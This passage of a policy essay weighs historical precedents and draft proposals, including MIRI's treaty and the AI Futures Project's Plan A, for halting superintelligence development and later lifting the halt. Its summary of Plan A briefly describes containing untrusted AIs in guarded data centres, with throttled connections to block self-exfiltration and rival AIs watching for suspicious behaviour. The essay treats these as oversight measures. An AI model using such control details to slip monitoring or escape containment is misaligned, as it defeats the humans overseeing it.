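In 2017, Republicans held 52 Senate seats, enough to repeal Obamacare without any Democratic votes, but seven of them voted against repeal without a replacement. Werner and Fram (2017) pointed out in *Senate rejects measure that would repeal Obamacare without replacing it* that six of the seven had supported a nearly identical bill in 2015. They knew then that Obama would veto it, but Trump was eager to sign the 2017 bill, and they would have had to answer to people who lost their insurance.

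The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1628 Obamacare Repeal Reconciliation Act of 2017* (2017) estimated that 17 million more people would be uninsured in 2018 under the bill. By 2026, the figure would reach 32 million and premiums would double, as MarketWatch's *CBO* (2017) reported. The two-year delay would have given Congress time to write a replacement, but much of the damage would have started before it ended.

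Politicians who endorse a halt while it has no chance of passing may behave like the senators who voted in 2015 for a bill the president was certain to veto. Such a vote, like a signature, may not commit a politician to much.

The Republicans still failed to repeal Obamacare when they had a replacement plan. Repeal with a replacement got two fewer votes than repeal without one, and the bill that left out nearly everything they disagreed about came closest to passing. These votes aren't strictly comparable, because the replacement needed 60 votes to get around the Senate's budget rules, and some senators may have voted differently knowing that it would fail. Even so, the replacement's poor result is a difficulty for anyone who uses Obamacare to argue that campaigners must agree first on what comes afterwards.

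### Leaving, but for where?

Britain's Leave campaign got further: on 23 June 2016, 51.9% of voters chose to leave the European Union. David Lidington, who was Europe minister at the time and campaigned to remain, writes in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum* (2026) that the campaign deliberately avoided specifying the relationship it wanted with the EU. He calls this "a shrewd electoral tactic" because it let the campaigners deflect criticism of any particular model. That is evidence against the worry that a campaign without a plan will suffer when opponents attack it.

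The vote to leave did not settle what would come next. According to Lidington, most of the leading campaigners wanted deregulation and open markets, whereas most Leave voters wanted protection and more government intervention. Theresa May, the new prime minister, started the legal process of leaving in March 2017, which gave the country two years to reach a deal or leave without one.

The House of Commons rejected May's deal by 432 votes to 202 on 15 January 2019, by 391 to 242 on 12 March and by 344 to 286 on 29 March, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliament's 'meaningful vote' on Brexit*. MPs also took control of the timetable to find out what they did support, voting on eight options on 27 March and again on four of them on 1 April. The March figures come from UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* (2019).

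| Option | 27 March, for–against | 1 April, for–against |
|---|---|---|
| Customs union with the EU | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Public vote to confirm any deal | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| Labour's alternative plan | 237–307 | |
| "Common market 2.0" (single market and a customs arrangement) | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| Cancel Brexit to avoid leaving without a deal | 184–293 | 191–292 |
| Leave without a deal | 160–400 | |
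| Trade preferences if talks failed | 139–422 | |
| Single market without a customs union | 65–377 | |

Every option lost both times, although a customs union came within three votes. The voting method was part of the trouble, because MPs voted yes or no on each option separately and could reject everything except their favourite without revealing what they would settle for. The Institute for Government's *Indicative votes on Brexit* reports that some people think another method would have worked better, such as repeated rounds that eliminate the least popular option. On 3 April the Commons tied 310–310 on whether to hold a third round, and the Speaker cast the deciding vote against it.

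MPs had also voted 321–278 against leaving without a deal, but this did not change the law. Britain would still leave without one unless it got more time or agreed on an alternative, so the government had to ask the EU for extensions. The deadlock ended only after Boris Johnson won a general election in December 2019, and Britain left on 31 January 2020, more than three and a half years after the referendum.

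Someone who wanted above all to leave the EU could call the strategy a success. Someone who feared extinction might likewise accept years of political chaos in exchange for a halt. But Brexit also kept ministers from dealing with other problems, and many people who had voted for it felt betrayed when large-scale immigration continued. A government can't leave a trading bloc without adopting some trade rules that apply immediately, so Parliament had to decide what came next. A halt to AI would not necessarily force such a decision.

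In 2018 the Independent Commission on Referendums, a group of politicians and academics, concluded that a referendum should come last, once voters can choose between worked-out options (quoted in Clark, *Only a second referendum can save us from Jeremy Corbyn*). Where the vote has to come first, the commission wanted the government to publish a detailed plan and Parliament to set the whole procedure in advance, including a possible second vote if the government fails to deliver the plan. Sceptical Scot (2018) stresses that this was not a call for a second Brexit vote, since the two-vote procedure would have to be in place before the first vote. Legislators could similarly set the procedure for lifting a halt in advance, without deciding the outcome.

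### United against one president

Political scientists call a group a negative coalition when its members disagree about most important issues but all reject the same thing. A coalition for an AI halt would fit this definition well, so it matters how such coalitions usually fare after they win.

The best data come from Ukraine. In November 2004, crowds of up to a million people filled Kyiv's main square to protest against a rigged presidential election and the government of Leonid Kuchma. They forced a new vote, which their candidate, Viktor Yushchenko, won. Many foreign observers saw the Orange Revolution as proof that a democratic generation had come of age.

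Beissinger (2013), in *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution*, tested this with two surveys. Researchers in Kyiv interviewed 2,044 adults in December 2004, soon after the big demonstrations. Another team interviewed 1,801 in March 2005, asking 357 questions on topics from land sales to church attendance. Beissinger used people's votes and whether they had protested to compare the protesters with everyone else. Between 13.6% and 18.6% of adults, about 5 to 7 million people, had joined the protests on the Orange side.

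They agreed on very little. Only 34% thought Ukraine needed a multi-party system, while 38% thought it did not. On foreign policy, 46% wanted closer relations mainly with the West, 22% preferred Russia and its neighbours, and a third wanted Ukraine to rely on itself. Beissinger grouped them statistically by their pattern of answers to nine political questions and found three groups of about equal size: nationalists who liked free markets, nationalists who didn't, and socialists.

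They shared a contempt for Kuchma. On a scale from 1 to 10, 93% of them rated him 3 or lower, and the average score in each of the three groups was 1.7 or 1.8. Ukrainian was also the native language of 92% of the protesters, compared with 31% of the people who opposed the revolution. A coalition that ranges from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice has no comparable bond.

The surveys have weaknesses. In March 2005, 62% of people who said they had voted reported choosing Yushchenko, but he had won only 52% of the vote, so some probably falsely claimed to have backed the winner. The March survey also included only about 335 protesters, too few for the gap between 34% and 38% to mean much. The broad finding of deep disagreement is much more reliable because it appears across many questions.

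The coalition broke up soon after it won. Yushchenko sacked his prime minister and main ally, Yulia Tymoshenko, within eight months. Their parties formed a government again after the 2007 election, but it collapsed after a year (Riabchuk, 2008). In 2010 Viktor Yanukovych, whom the protesters had kept out of the presidency, won it in an ordinary election. Beissinger thinks that quickly assembled negative coalitions are prone to breaking up, because organisers who need hundreds of thousands of people within days can't be selective about what they believe. He found that commitment to democracy was a similarly weak motive among protesters in Tunisia and Egypt in 2011.

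This explanation fits the facts, but personal rivalry between Yushchenko and Tymoshenko might also account for much of the collapse. Beissinger also notes that several of the coalitions that overthrew communist governments around 1989 fell apart just as thoroughly, but their countries stayed democratic, helped by strong incentives from abroad. A coalition's achievement can therefore outlast the coalition. Krueger doesn't need Christian leaders and union officials to remain allies once a halt begins, as long as something else keeps the halt in place.

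### Who gains from deadlock?

The cases that held seem to differ from the ones that went badly in what happened if people never agreed on the next step, how much work it took to keep the first step in place, and whether a deadline forced a choice.

| Case | If nobody agreed | Effort needed afterwards | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Every country kept its claim | Little | None |
| Whaling | The ban continued | Some, mostly monitoring and diplomacy | A review by 1990, with no penalty for inaction |
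| Australian republic | The Queen stayed | None, since the first step never happened | Referendum day |
| Obamacare | Millions would have lost insurance | Writing a whole new system | About two years |
| Brexit | Britain would have left without a deal | Years of negotiation | Two years, later extended |
| Ukraine | The old rulers could return | Governing the country | Regular elections |

The table can't show which of the three features matters most, because each can be present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations, and there are fewer than eight cases. Such features are also easy to spot once the outcome is known. Other differences could matter just as much. For instance, the twelve governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty could bargain with each other far more easily than millions of Ukrainian protesters could.

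Still, the cases suggest asking who benefits if talks about the future fail. Opponents of whaling could relax after 1982 because deadlock kept the ban in place. British MPs who opposed leaving without a deal could not, because deadlock risked exactly that outcome. An indefinite halt to AI would, like the whaling ban, continue through a deadlock, whereas under a six-month pause anyone who wanted to race would only have to block an agreement until the time ran out. A review date is fairly harmless if the halt continues when people miss it.

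However, a deadlock that suits one part of the coalition may become intolerable to another. Bengio and others who want superintelligence once it is safe might accept a deadlock for five years but resent it after twenty, as the Japanese delegate did after only a few. Whether a halt would ever end in practice is a separate and serious question.

The effort needed to maintain a halt is a bigger problem for Krueger's argument. Antarctica stays empty largely because it is cold and remote, and a whaling fleet is hard to hide for long. Governments would have to keep paying for a halt to AI, and its supporters could split over each budget vote.

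An AI halt would also have to survive departures better than the whaling ban did. Norway went on killing several hundred whales a year, but this did not undo what the rest of the world had achieved. If Krueger is right about the danger, a single country that left to build superintelligence could undo everything the halt had achieved.

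## Which questions have to be answered before a halt can begin?

Dean Ball thinks the signers of the Statement on Superintelligence skipped the hard part. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that when the statement came out in October 2025, Ball objected that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". Governments would need some kind of global authority to stop every company and country from building superintelligence, and Ball thought that authority could be very dangerous too. His objection is about what the people drafting a halt would have to write down, and has little to do with whether a campaign needs a plan to win support.

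### "Never" is easier to write than "not yet"

Scott Alexander replied that people can declare what they care about first, then start on specific plans once they know how many others agree. He compared the Statement with calls to abolish slavery, which abolitionists could make without having drafted the law. He also asked why even the sort of halt Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball partly accepted the comparison. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to "until proven safe" because somebody would have to prove it, and he didn't see how that research could go on under a ban. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had imagined the authors added the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts Ball would have stayed silent.

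Ball has a point. Abolitionists wanted slavery to end for good, so they never needed a test for bringing it back. A permanent ban on superintelligence would still require definitions and inspectors, but not a safety standard for lifting the ban or people to judge whether it had been met. The Statement is more moderate because it sets a condition for lifting the ban, but that condition also makes it harder to turn into law.

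Max Tegmark argued that people were right to call for bans on child labour and child pornography before anyone had defined the terms. Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagree about the nature of intelligence. Mowshowitz grants that child labour is easier to limit but thinks the principle is the same.

Tegmark is right that a campaign can begin without settling the details, but Ball is right that a law has to specify them. Reformers could attack child labour in general terms, but Britain's Factory Act of 1833 had to set a minimum age, nine, for work in most textile mills, and it created inspectors to enforce the rule. Mistaking an eight-year-old for a nine-year-old was also a much less serious error than letting a company build a superintelligence would be.

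In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira, Ball predicted that lawmakers would define superintelligence so broadly that they would also ban useful systems, such as one that had solved the open problems of mathematics without endangering anyone. He argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a forbidden system, in a confined setting, to find out whether it was safe. Only a group with special permission, "perhaps a global governmental cartel", could do this, so it would have a monopoly.

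Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. An agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could list the harms that society won't accept, and companies would have to persuade independent experts that a new system was unlikely to cause them. For a very powerful system, the company would also have to show that it could keep it under control. Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused terrible birth defects. He misremembered the history. The FDA had refused to approve the drug, so most of the harm happened outside the United States. The actual history supports his argument better, because the FDA's reviewer had no rule about missing limbs but could keep asking for evidence.

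Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system rather than a ban, and he expected problems with it too. Regulators approve an aeroplane by checking specific facts about its parts, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, but nobody has a list of facts to check for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected that once an agency could refuse permission, industries and professions that stood to lose from AI would press it to refuse over lost jobs.

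Tegmark's agency would also mean that governments never have to choose a day to lift the halt, because it would approve or reject each new system separately. That would spare them a great debate about the future, but it would leave the public out, just as the FDA approves drugs without a public vote on whether people want them to exist.

### What can't wait

A good way to sort out which questions must be answered before a halt is to ask what would happen if the first law or treaty left each of them out. For example, if the rules didn't say what to stop, inspectors arriving at a data centre on the first day would decide for themselves or call someone else to decide.

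| Question | Needed at the start? | If the text leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| What may nobody build or study? | Yes | Inspectors and companies draw the line themselves |
| Who checks, and what may they see? | Yes | Each country suspects the others of cheating |
| What happens if nobody can agree on the next step? | Yes | Lawyers argue over whether the halt has expired |
| Who can change or lift the halt, and by what vote? | Yes | Whoever can repeal the law or leave the treaty decides |
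| What test must AI developers pass first? | Partly | The people who can lift the halt choose the test |
| How fast should development go afterwards? | No | Nothing changes while the halt lasts |
| What kind of society should people aim for? | No | Nothing changes while the halt lasts |

Drafters could easily overlook the question of who can lift the halt, because a default applies even if the law doesn't address it. If Congress banned frontier training and wrote nothing about ending the ban, a later Congress could repeal it in the ordinary way. Krueger wants everyone to have a say in what follows, but under such a law the decision would fall to whichever party next controlled Congress and the White House.

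The test for lifting the halt may not have to be settled before the halt begins. Governments can first choose the officials who will decide and let them work out the test later, much as a country appoints judges before it knows what cases will come up. People who trust those officials can accept this. But someone who suspects they will give in to the AI companies, or never approve anything, will want the test in writing before she supports the halt.

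### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting its prohibition, scientific consensus and public buy-in, but does not say who would judge whether either has been met. The prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so they are necessary but not sufficient. A signatory could consistently want to keep the prohibition for another fifty years after both are met.

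A judge would first have to decide which scientists count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The company staff know the most capable systems best, but many of them would get rich if development resumed. Tegmark would leave such people out. That is sensible for medicines, but here it would exclude much of the relevant expertise.

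The scientists would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and expects that people will have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level instead. According to Tegmark, a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must calculate that the reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. AI researchers are nowhere near that confident. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

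A rule could define "broad scientific consensus" as, say, nine in ten researchers putting the risk below 1%. But the researchers would mostly be reporting a judgement, whereas a reactor engineer can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves. A government could also get the answer it wanted by choosing whom to ask. Tegmark's agency would at least require quantitative evidence about a particular system, but that would still leave open how much evidence is enough.

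Bryson Gillette's poll gives some idea of how much public buy-in superhuman AI might get. In the poll, 30% answered "never", 34% answered "once it is safe", and about 16% were already content for companies to go ahead. If scientists announced that superhuman AI was safe, and everyone believed them and kept to their answers, about half of adults would be in favour, 30% against and the rest unsure. The supporters would probably win a referendum but fall short if the rule required 60% of all adults. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is strong buy-in, and the poll left out the more than 95% of humanity who live outside the United States.

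A reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had met both conditions in advance. The reader is probably right, but few technologies needed to meet them.

None of this is a serious fault in a petition. But if a treaty copied the two conditions word for word, governments that wanted to resume would conclude that the conditions had been met, and the rest would disagree.

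### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues quote the Statement and describe how its prohibition could work in practice. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents their fifteen-article draft as one example of an agreement. They expect governments to negotiate the details, and they call many of their own numbers guesses.

The articles define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely use that definition to decide whether a system is legal, so the articles instead limit computing power, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations by a computer chip). Companies could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need approval, and above 10²⁴ they would need a special exemption. If someone exceeded these limits without authorisation, the other countries would assume they were trying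 to build superintelligence.

The limit is strict. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the computing power it allows. People could keep using existing models, but companies could train them for only another 10²³ operations.

To keep anyone from passing the limit in secret, Scher and colleagues would ban large groups of AI chips outside monitored buildings. The time a group of chips needs to reach the limit is roughly

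time = 10²⁴ / (number of chips × operations per second for each chip)

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A company running 100,000 of them at full speed would reach the limit in under three hours, while one running 16 would take two years. The most anyone could keep without monitoring is therefore 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Drafters could not set these numbers permanently, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, in four years a company could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 81 times as many today. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, and would let a new Coalition Technical Body propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the body's head could change them immediately,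 but after thirty days the change would need approval from an Executive Council.

That Council would initially have two members, the United States and China. Inspectors from both would have to approve each training run in the monitored range. Other countries could join the agreement, attend the Council's meetings and suggest amendments, which the Council could ignore. A country such as India might give up frontier AI and have no vote on when to resume.

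The provisions on ending the halt are short:

- **Duration.** Unlimited.
- **Review.** All the parties meet every three years to assess whether the agreement is achieving its purposes.
- **Amendment.** Both members of the Executive Council have to agree.
- **Withdrawal.** A country can leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

None of these includes a test for deciding when to lift the halt. The International Whaling Commission's members at least promised that by a certain year they would consider changing their catch limit. Governments at these reviews would mainly ask whether the halt was working. If the United States and China disagreed about resuming development, the halt would continue.

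The treaty would also limit the right to withdraw. Before leaving, a country would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making more, so that it couldn't use its exit to restart the race. If it then tried to build superintelligence anyway, the remaining countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues say they have found little precedent for these exit rules.

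The explanation of the treaty discusses when governments might lift the restrictions, but the rules on revising or leaving the treaty do not. The conditions "may include" a field of alignment research with years of success behind it, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a development project that the whole world can monitor. Leaders may also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. This list is more helpful than the Statement's "broad scientific consensus", because people can check a track record, but it omits the Statement's other condition, public buy-in.

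This is, to a fair extent, the cartel that Ball predicted. Two governments would decide who may train large models, and the suggested way to resume work on superintelligence is a single internationally monitored project. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but reply that if the race continues, one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence with very little public oversight. I think this is a good reason to prefer their halt to the race, but it doesn't explain how the public would control the project afterwards.

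Advocates of a halt have a partial answer to Ball's question about research. Scientists could study existing models, train small ones freely and apply for exemptions from the computing limit for safety evaluations, but they could not build the next generation to see how it behaves. If Ball is right that nobody can judge a superintelligence without building large parts of it, this research would not be enough, and the international project would have to do the rest.

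Governments that can't yet answer all these questions could begin with measures that merely keep a shutdown possible. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders, notes that countries might want to do this first. The annotators advise against it because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not get much clearer in time.

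### How much Plan A settles

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the full scenario for Plan A, came out in July 2026. It runs year by year from the present to 2040, when superintelligence arrives ten years later than it otherwise would have. The team offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Combining the accounts in *Introducing Plan A* and *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, the main steps are:

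1. In the late 2020s, the United States and China agree to declare their AI chips and let each other's auditors into the data centres. The world pauses all new training runs.
2. After long negotiations, training resumes. Companies have to publish their research methods, and the two countries set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, which they raise together.
3. In the mid-2030s, they pause again, at AI about as capable as the most brilliant humans.
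4. Enormous numbers of these AIs work on alignment, and on most other problems, inside heavily guarded data centres.
5. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few things such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

The order of the first two steps supports Krueger's argument. Even in this detailed plan, governments stop training first and then spend a long time negotiating the rules for resuming. The planners know what they want to happen next, but in their scenario not all the governments have agreed to it when the halt begins.

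Life between the pauses would hardly feel like a halt, since companies could still train and sell AI below the ceiling in monitored data centres. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would have jobs, a figure Kokotajlo discussed with the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would limit economic growth to one doubling a year and keep the fastest growth inside special zones that other countries could watch. They would also pay everyone a dividend, rising from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for the collapse in most prices. The plan goes into this much detail even though its figures depend on a very speculative economic model.

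The route to superintelligence would begin with alignment research done by AIs that people would not have to trust. The connections out of the data centres would be so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Researchers would use the guarded AIs to build more trustworthy ones, then use those to look for a design they could perhaps prove safe mathematically. If alignment remained unsolved, the second pause could continue indefinitely.

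At the end, however, people would rely heavily on the AIs to tell them when it was safe to go further. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that if the aligned AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time. This clearly answers who decides, but it is far from "strong public buy-in".

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and could see what the others were doing, with no single world regulator. This only partly answers Ball's objection. Several companies in several countries would have AI of similar strength, but the United States and China would still set the ceiling for everyone, and other countries would be observers with little say.

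Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He told Lawfare that the scenario simply assumes the American government does what the team recommends. By contrast, the team worked hard to explain why China would agree.

### What people would have to agree on about the long run

A person who never wants superintelligence could sign MIRI's fifteen articles. She might dislike the word "premature" in the title, and the appendix whose last two stages have the world solve the remaining problems and then build superintelligence safely. But Scher and colleagues call that path hypothetical, and the rules on duration and amendment would not commit her to it. A deadlock would also favour her. Someone like Bengio, who hopes for safe superintelligence one day, could sign too if he trusted Washington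 and Beijing to recognise when it could be built safely.

She could also support the first step of Plan A, but probably not the second, when governments would start raising the ceiling again and most people would be on their way to losing their jobs. Many union members and religious conservatives would presumably withdraw their support too. Plan A as a whole therefore needs much more agreement about where the world is going.

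Alexander expects that each country would give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and that the AIs would then bargain over any conflicts. People would have to accept that AI will run much of the world, but they would not need to share the same values or agree on what a good world is. It is unclear whether they would accept such a bargain, which Alexander himself calls "incomprehensible".

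The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative called Plan S, a halt without the rising ceiling. In its authors' preferred version, the world stops making frontier AI more capable, spends several years thinking and planning, and then resumes. This is almost exactly Krueger's proposal, except that it assumes people will resume. One author, replying to a reader of the project's announcement, called Plan S a serious option that "might even be better than Plan A".

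*A Short Summary of AI 2040* argues that the choice between Plan S and the alternative depends on how long a deal with China would last, and on whether slightly more capable AIs would help with safety early on. Someone who expects a stable deal should lean towards Plan S, while someone who expects it to collapse should want to use the time quickly. People who want the same future could easily disagree on these questions of fact. The choice is mostly about values only for someone who never wants superintelligence.

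Another reader of the same announcement wanted to leave later decisions to "smarter and wiser future people", except where those decisions affect what has to be decided now. That is a good rule, but it would make two clauses in the first text hard to write.

One question is whether research into better ways of training AI may continue. The MIRI draft would forbid it, while Plan A would allow it within limits and make scientists publish what they found. A reader who thinks shared ideas drive AI forward wanted to punish people for spreading them. One of Plan A's authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Publishing makes more sense for people who intend to build more capable systems soon and want outsiders to catch mistakes. Those who intend to wait for decades, or forever, have a stronger reason to ban the research. Drafters would have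 to choose on the first day, and their choice would depend partly on what they hoped would happen later.

The other clause is about chips. Scher and colleagues would keep existing chips running under supervision, so that people could use today's AI. Plan A would have countries build many more, but America's new data centres would go to Mongolia and China's to Canada, so that each country would lose its new computing power if the deal broke down. Krueger would get rid of the advanced chips and the factories, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. This would make cheating much harder, but it would also largely determine how soon anyone could resume. A researcher who hopes for safe superintelligence within fifteen years could sign the MIRI draft alongside someone who never wants it, but would have good reason to refuse Krueger's version.

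## Would a halt keep the choice open, or become permanent?

Anyone who hopes for safe superintelligence one day will worry that a halt could take away the choice to build it. Krueger wants people to decide later what future to aim for, which assumes that they will still be able to. If nobody could ever lift the halt, agreeing to it would settle that question, and people who never want superintelligence would get their way without having to argue for it.

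Two papers from 1974 explain why putting off a choice can be worthwhile. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote about developing wild land, and Claude Henry wrote about investment in general. All three found that planners who compare only average benefits will make irreversible choices too readily.

Suppose a dam is worth 10 to a region. The valley it would flood is worth either 18 or nothing, with equal odds, so 9 on average. A planner who has to choose today should build the dam. But if a survey next year will reveal what the valley is worth, she can wait, then keep the valley if it is worth 18 and build if it isn't. On average she gets 14. The extra 4 is the option value, and she should wait if the loss from a year's delay is smaller than that.

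Waiting only helps if she learns something that could change her mind and can still build the dam next year. If waiting meant that nobody could ever build it, she would in effect be choosing the valley, which is worth 9.

Building a superintelligence that kills everyone could never be undone, so a halt seems like the more flexible choice. How flexible it is depends on how likely it is that people could and would resume development.

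### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, to show how the argument works. Count extinction as 0 and safe superintelligence as 1. If building now carries a risk p of extinction, it is worth 1 − p. Suppose that research during a halt would cut the risk to 5%, and that the delay would cost 5% of the benefits. Resuming is then worth 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Let v be the value of a future in which nobody ever builds superintelligence, and s the chance that people resume. The halt beats building now if

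s × 0.9025 + (1 − s) × v > 1 − p

| Risk of building now (p) | Value of never building (v) | Value of building now | When the halt wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | If the chance of resuming is above about 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | If the chance of resuming is above about 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.95 | Never |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Whatever the chance of resuming |

Someone who puts the risk at 20% and would be sad to live without superintelligence should refuse a halt that has more than about a one-in-six chance of being permanent. Someone who puts the risk at 50%, as Irving does, can accept a much higher chance that it is permanent. If the risk is above 70%, even a permanent halt is better than building now.

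At a risk of 5%, the halt is the worse choice because the example assumes that research can't get the risk any lower. *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that a pause could make sense even at that level. If research cut the risk to 1% and the delay reduced the value by only 2%, resuming would be worth about 0.97 instead of 0.95. But with v at 0.3, the halt would be the better choice only if the chance of resuming were above 97%. People who think the danger is small can therefore support a halt only if they are almost certain it will end.

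Most of the gain in this example comes from making superintelligence safer, which isn't quite option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. That kind of value appears if the research fails and the risk is still 20%. Resuming would then be worth 0.76, so someone who values never building superintelligence at 0.9 would keep the halt in place and be glad she had waited to find out. Someone who values never building it at 0.3 would resume anyway, so the failure wouldn't change her choice.

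People can also support a halt for opposite reasons. Suppose one supporter puts the risk at 50% and values never building at 0.3, while another puts the risk at 20% and values never building at 0.95. If both think there is a 60% chance of resuming, both clearly do better with the halt than with the race. Now suppose the research succeeds and they agree that the risk has fallen to 5%. The first supporter would lose about 0.6 if the halt continued, and the second would lose about 0.05 if it ended. They would now be on opposite sides, and further research couldn't resolve the dispute because they already agree on the facts. Even before the halt starts, each has a reason to fight over the rules for resuming, because those rules affect s.

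### Reasons to expect a halt to last

wolajacy thinks a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest. In this account only two forces drive AI forward: Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and the mood of the markets, and once the momentum is gone it will be hard to get back.

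Lost momentum is a better reason to expect a long halt than a permanent one. AI optimism was the main driver of stock market gains in the year to September, according to Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race* (2026), and investors who lost a lot of money in a halt might not return as soon as it ended. But AI funding also collapsed in the 1970s and in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. Moore's law would also make restarting cheaper over time. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $600 million in ten years.

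How much momentum a halt would destroy depends on its design. Constantin reports that Hendrycks would stop the biggest training runs indefinitely but let companies keep selling inference, which means running finished models for customers. The companies would keep some revenue and a reason to maintain their data centres. They could spend the time making models more reliable and secure, and helping to fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Irving would have a company that pauses on its own move its researchers to alignment and product work, so it wouldn't have to rebuild its teams later. Krueger's plan to remove the chips and the factories would stop both of wolajacy's forces, so the objection is much stronger against his plan than against Hendrycks's.

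Politics might be a bigger obstacle to ending a halt than money. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a supporter of a pause talks to antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, and comes away less keen on one. antra says that politics make unpausing "virtually impossible" and that rational people can see this coming. If so, anyone who wants superintelligence and expects a permanent ban has a reason to oppose the halt before it starts, or to cheat from the first day.

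Nuclear power is a common example of a halt that lasts. A reader of one of Grace's posts wrote that regulators whose only job is to prevent accidents end up keeping a technology paused forever. But orders for new American reactors were falling before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, largely because of rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand. Existing reactors kept running, and in 2012 the regulator licensed two new ones in Georgia. Still, officials do get more blame for an accident than for electricity that nobody generated. With AI, they would have an even stronger incentive to keep a halt in place, because the accident they feared might be the end of humanity.

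The conditions for resuming could also be too demanding, as they proved to be for commercial whaling. Few technologies could have met the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence. Resuming can be unlikely even if each party whose approval is needed would probably agree. If scientists, the public, Washington and Beijing each had an 80% chance of agreeing to resume, and decided independently, the chance that all four agreed would be 41%. In the worked example, that chance is high enough to justify a halt for someone who puts the risk at 50%, but far too low for someone who puts it at 20%. Real decisions would influence each other, though, and people could try again after a refusal.

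Some restrictions on biological research have been temporary, while others have lasted. In 1974 leading biologists called for a stop to certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, the US government issued guidelines in 1976, and the research went ahead. In January 2012 scientists who worked on making bird flu spread more easily announced a 60-day pause, which lasted about a year. The US government stopped funding similar experiments in 2014 and started again in 2017. But many countries ban human cloning and the editing of embryos that will become children, and few seem eager to lift those bans.

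In the pauses that ended, the main worry was accidents or misuse, which safety rules could reduce. By contrast, many people object to cloning a child even if the procedure is safe. A coalition for halting AI would include people with both kinds of objection, so it is hard to know which precedents a halt would follow. Krueger wants everyone to have a say, so it is somewhat worrying that the pauses that ended quickly were ones where a few experts made most of the decisions.

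### "Forever is a long time"

Grace thinks there is little risk that people would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She finds the opposite view so odd that she wonders whether she is missing something, and she compares it to a burning person refusing help for fear of never getting warm again. If advanced AI is as wonderful as its supporters believe, she says, people will probably not forget about it.

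Like Krueger's burning house, the comparison describes a risk near 100%, where even a permanent halt is better than carrying on. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, the choice depends on how low the chance of never restarting is. Grace doesn't give a number, but if she means less than about 17%, that person should also support the halt.

A small chance of resuming each year adds up. If governments had only a 3% chance of agreeing to resume in any given year, they would have a 46% chance of resuming within twenty years and a 95% chance within a century. For a halt to be permanent, the yearly chance would have to keep shrinking, perhaps because the institutions enforcing the halt grew stronger or people lost interest in the technology. That could happen, but wolajacy's argument about lost momentum doesn't show that it would.

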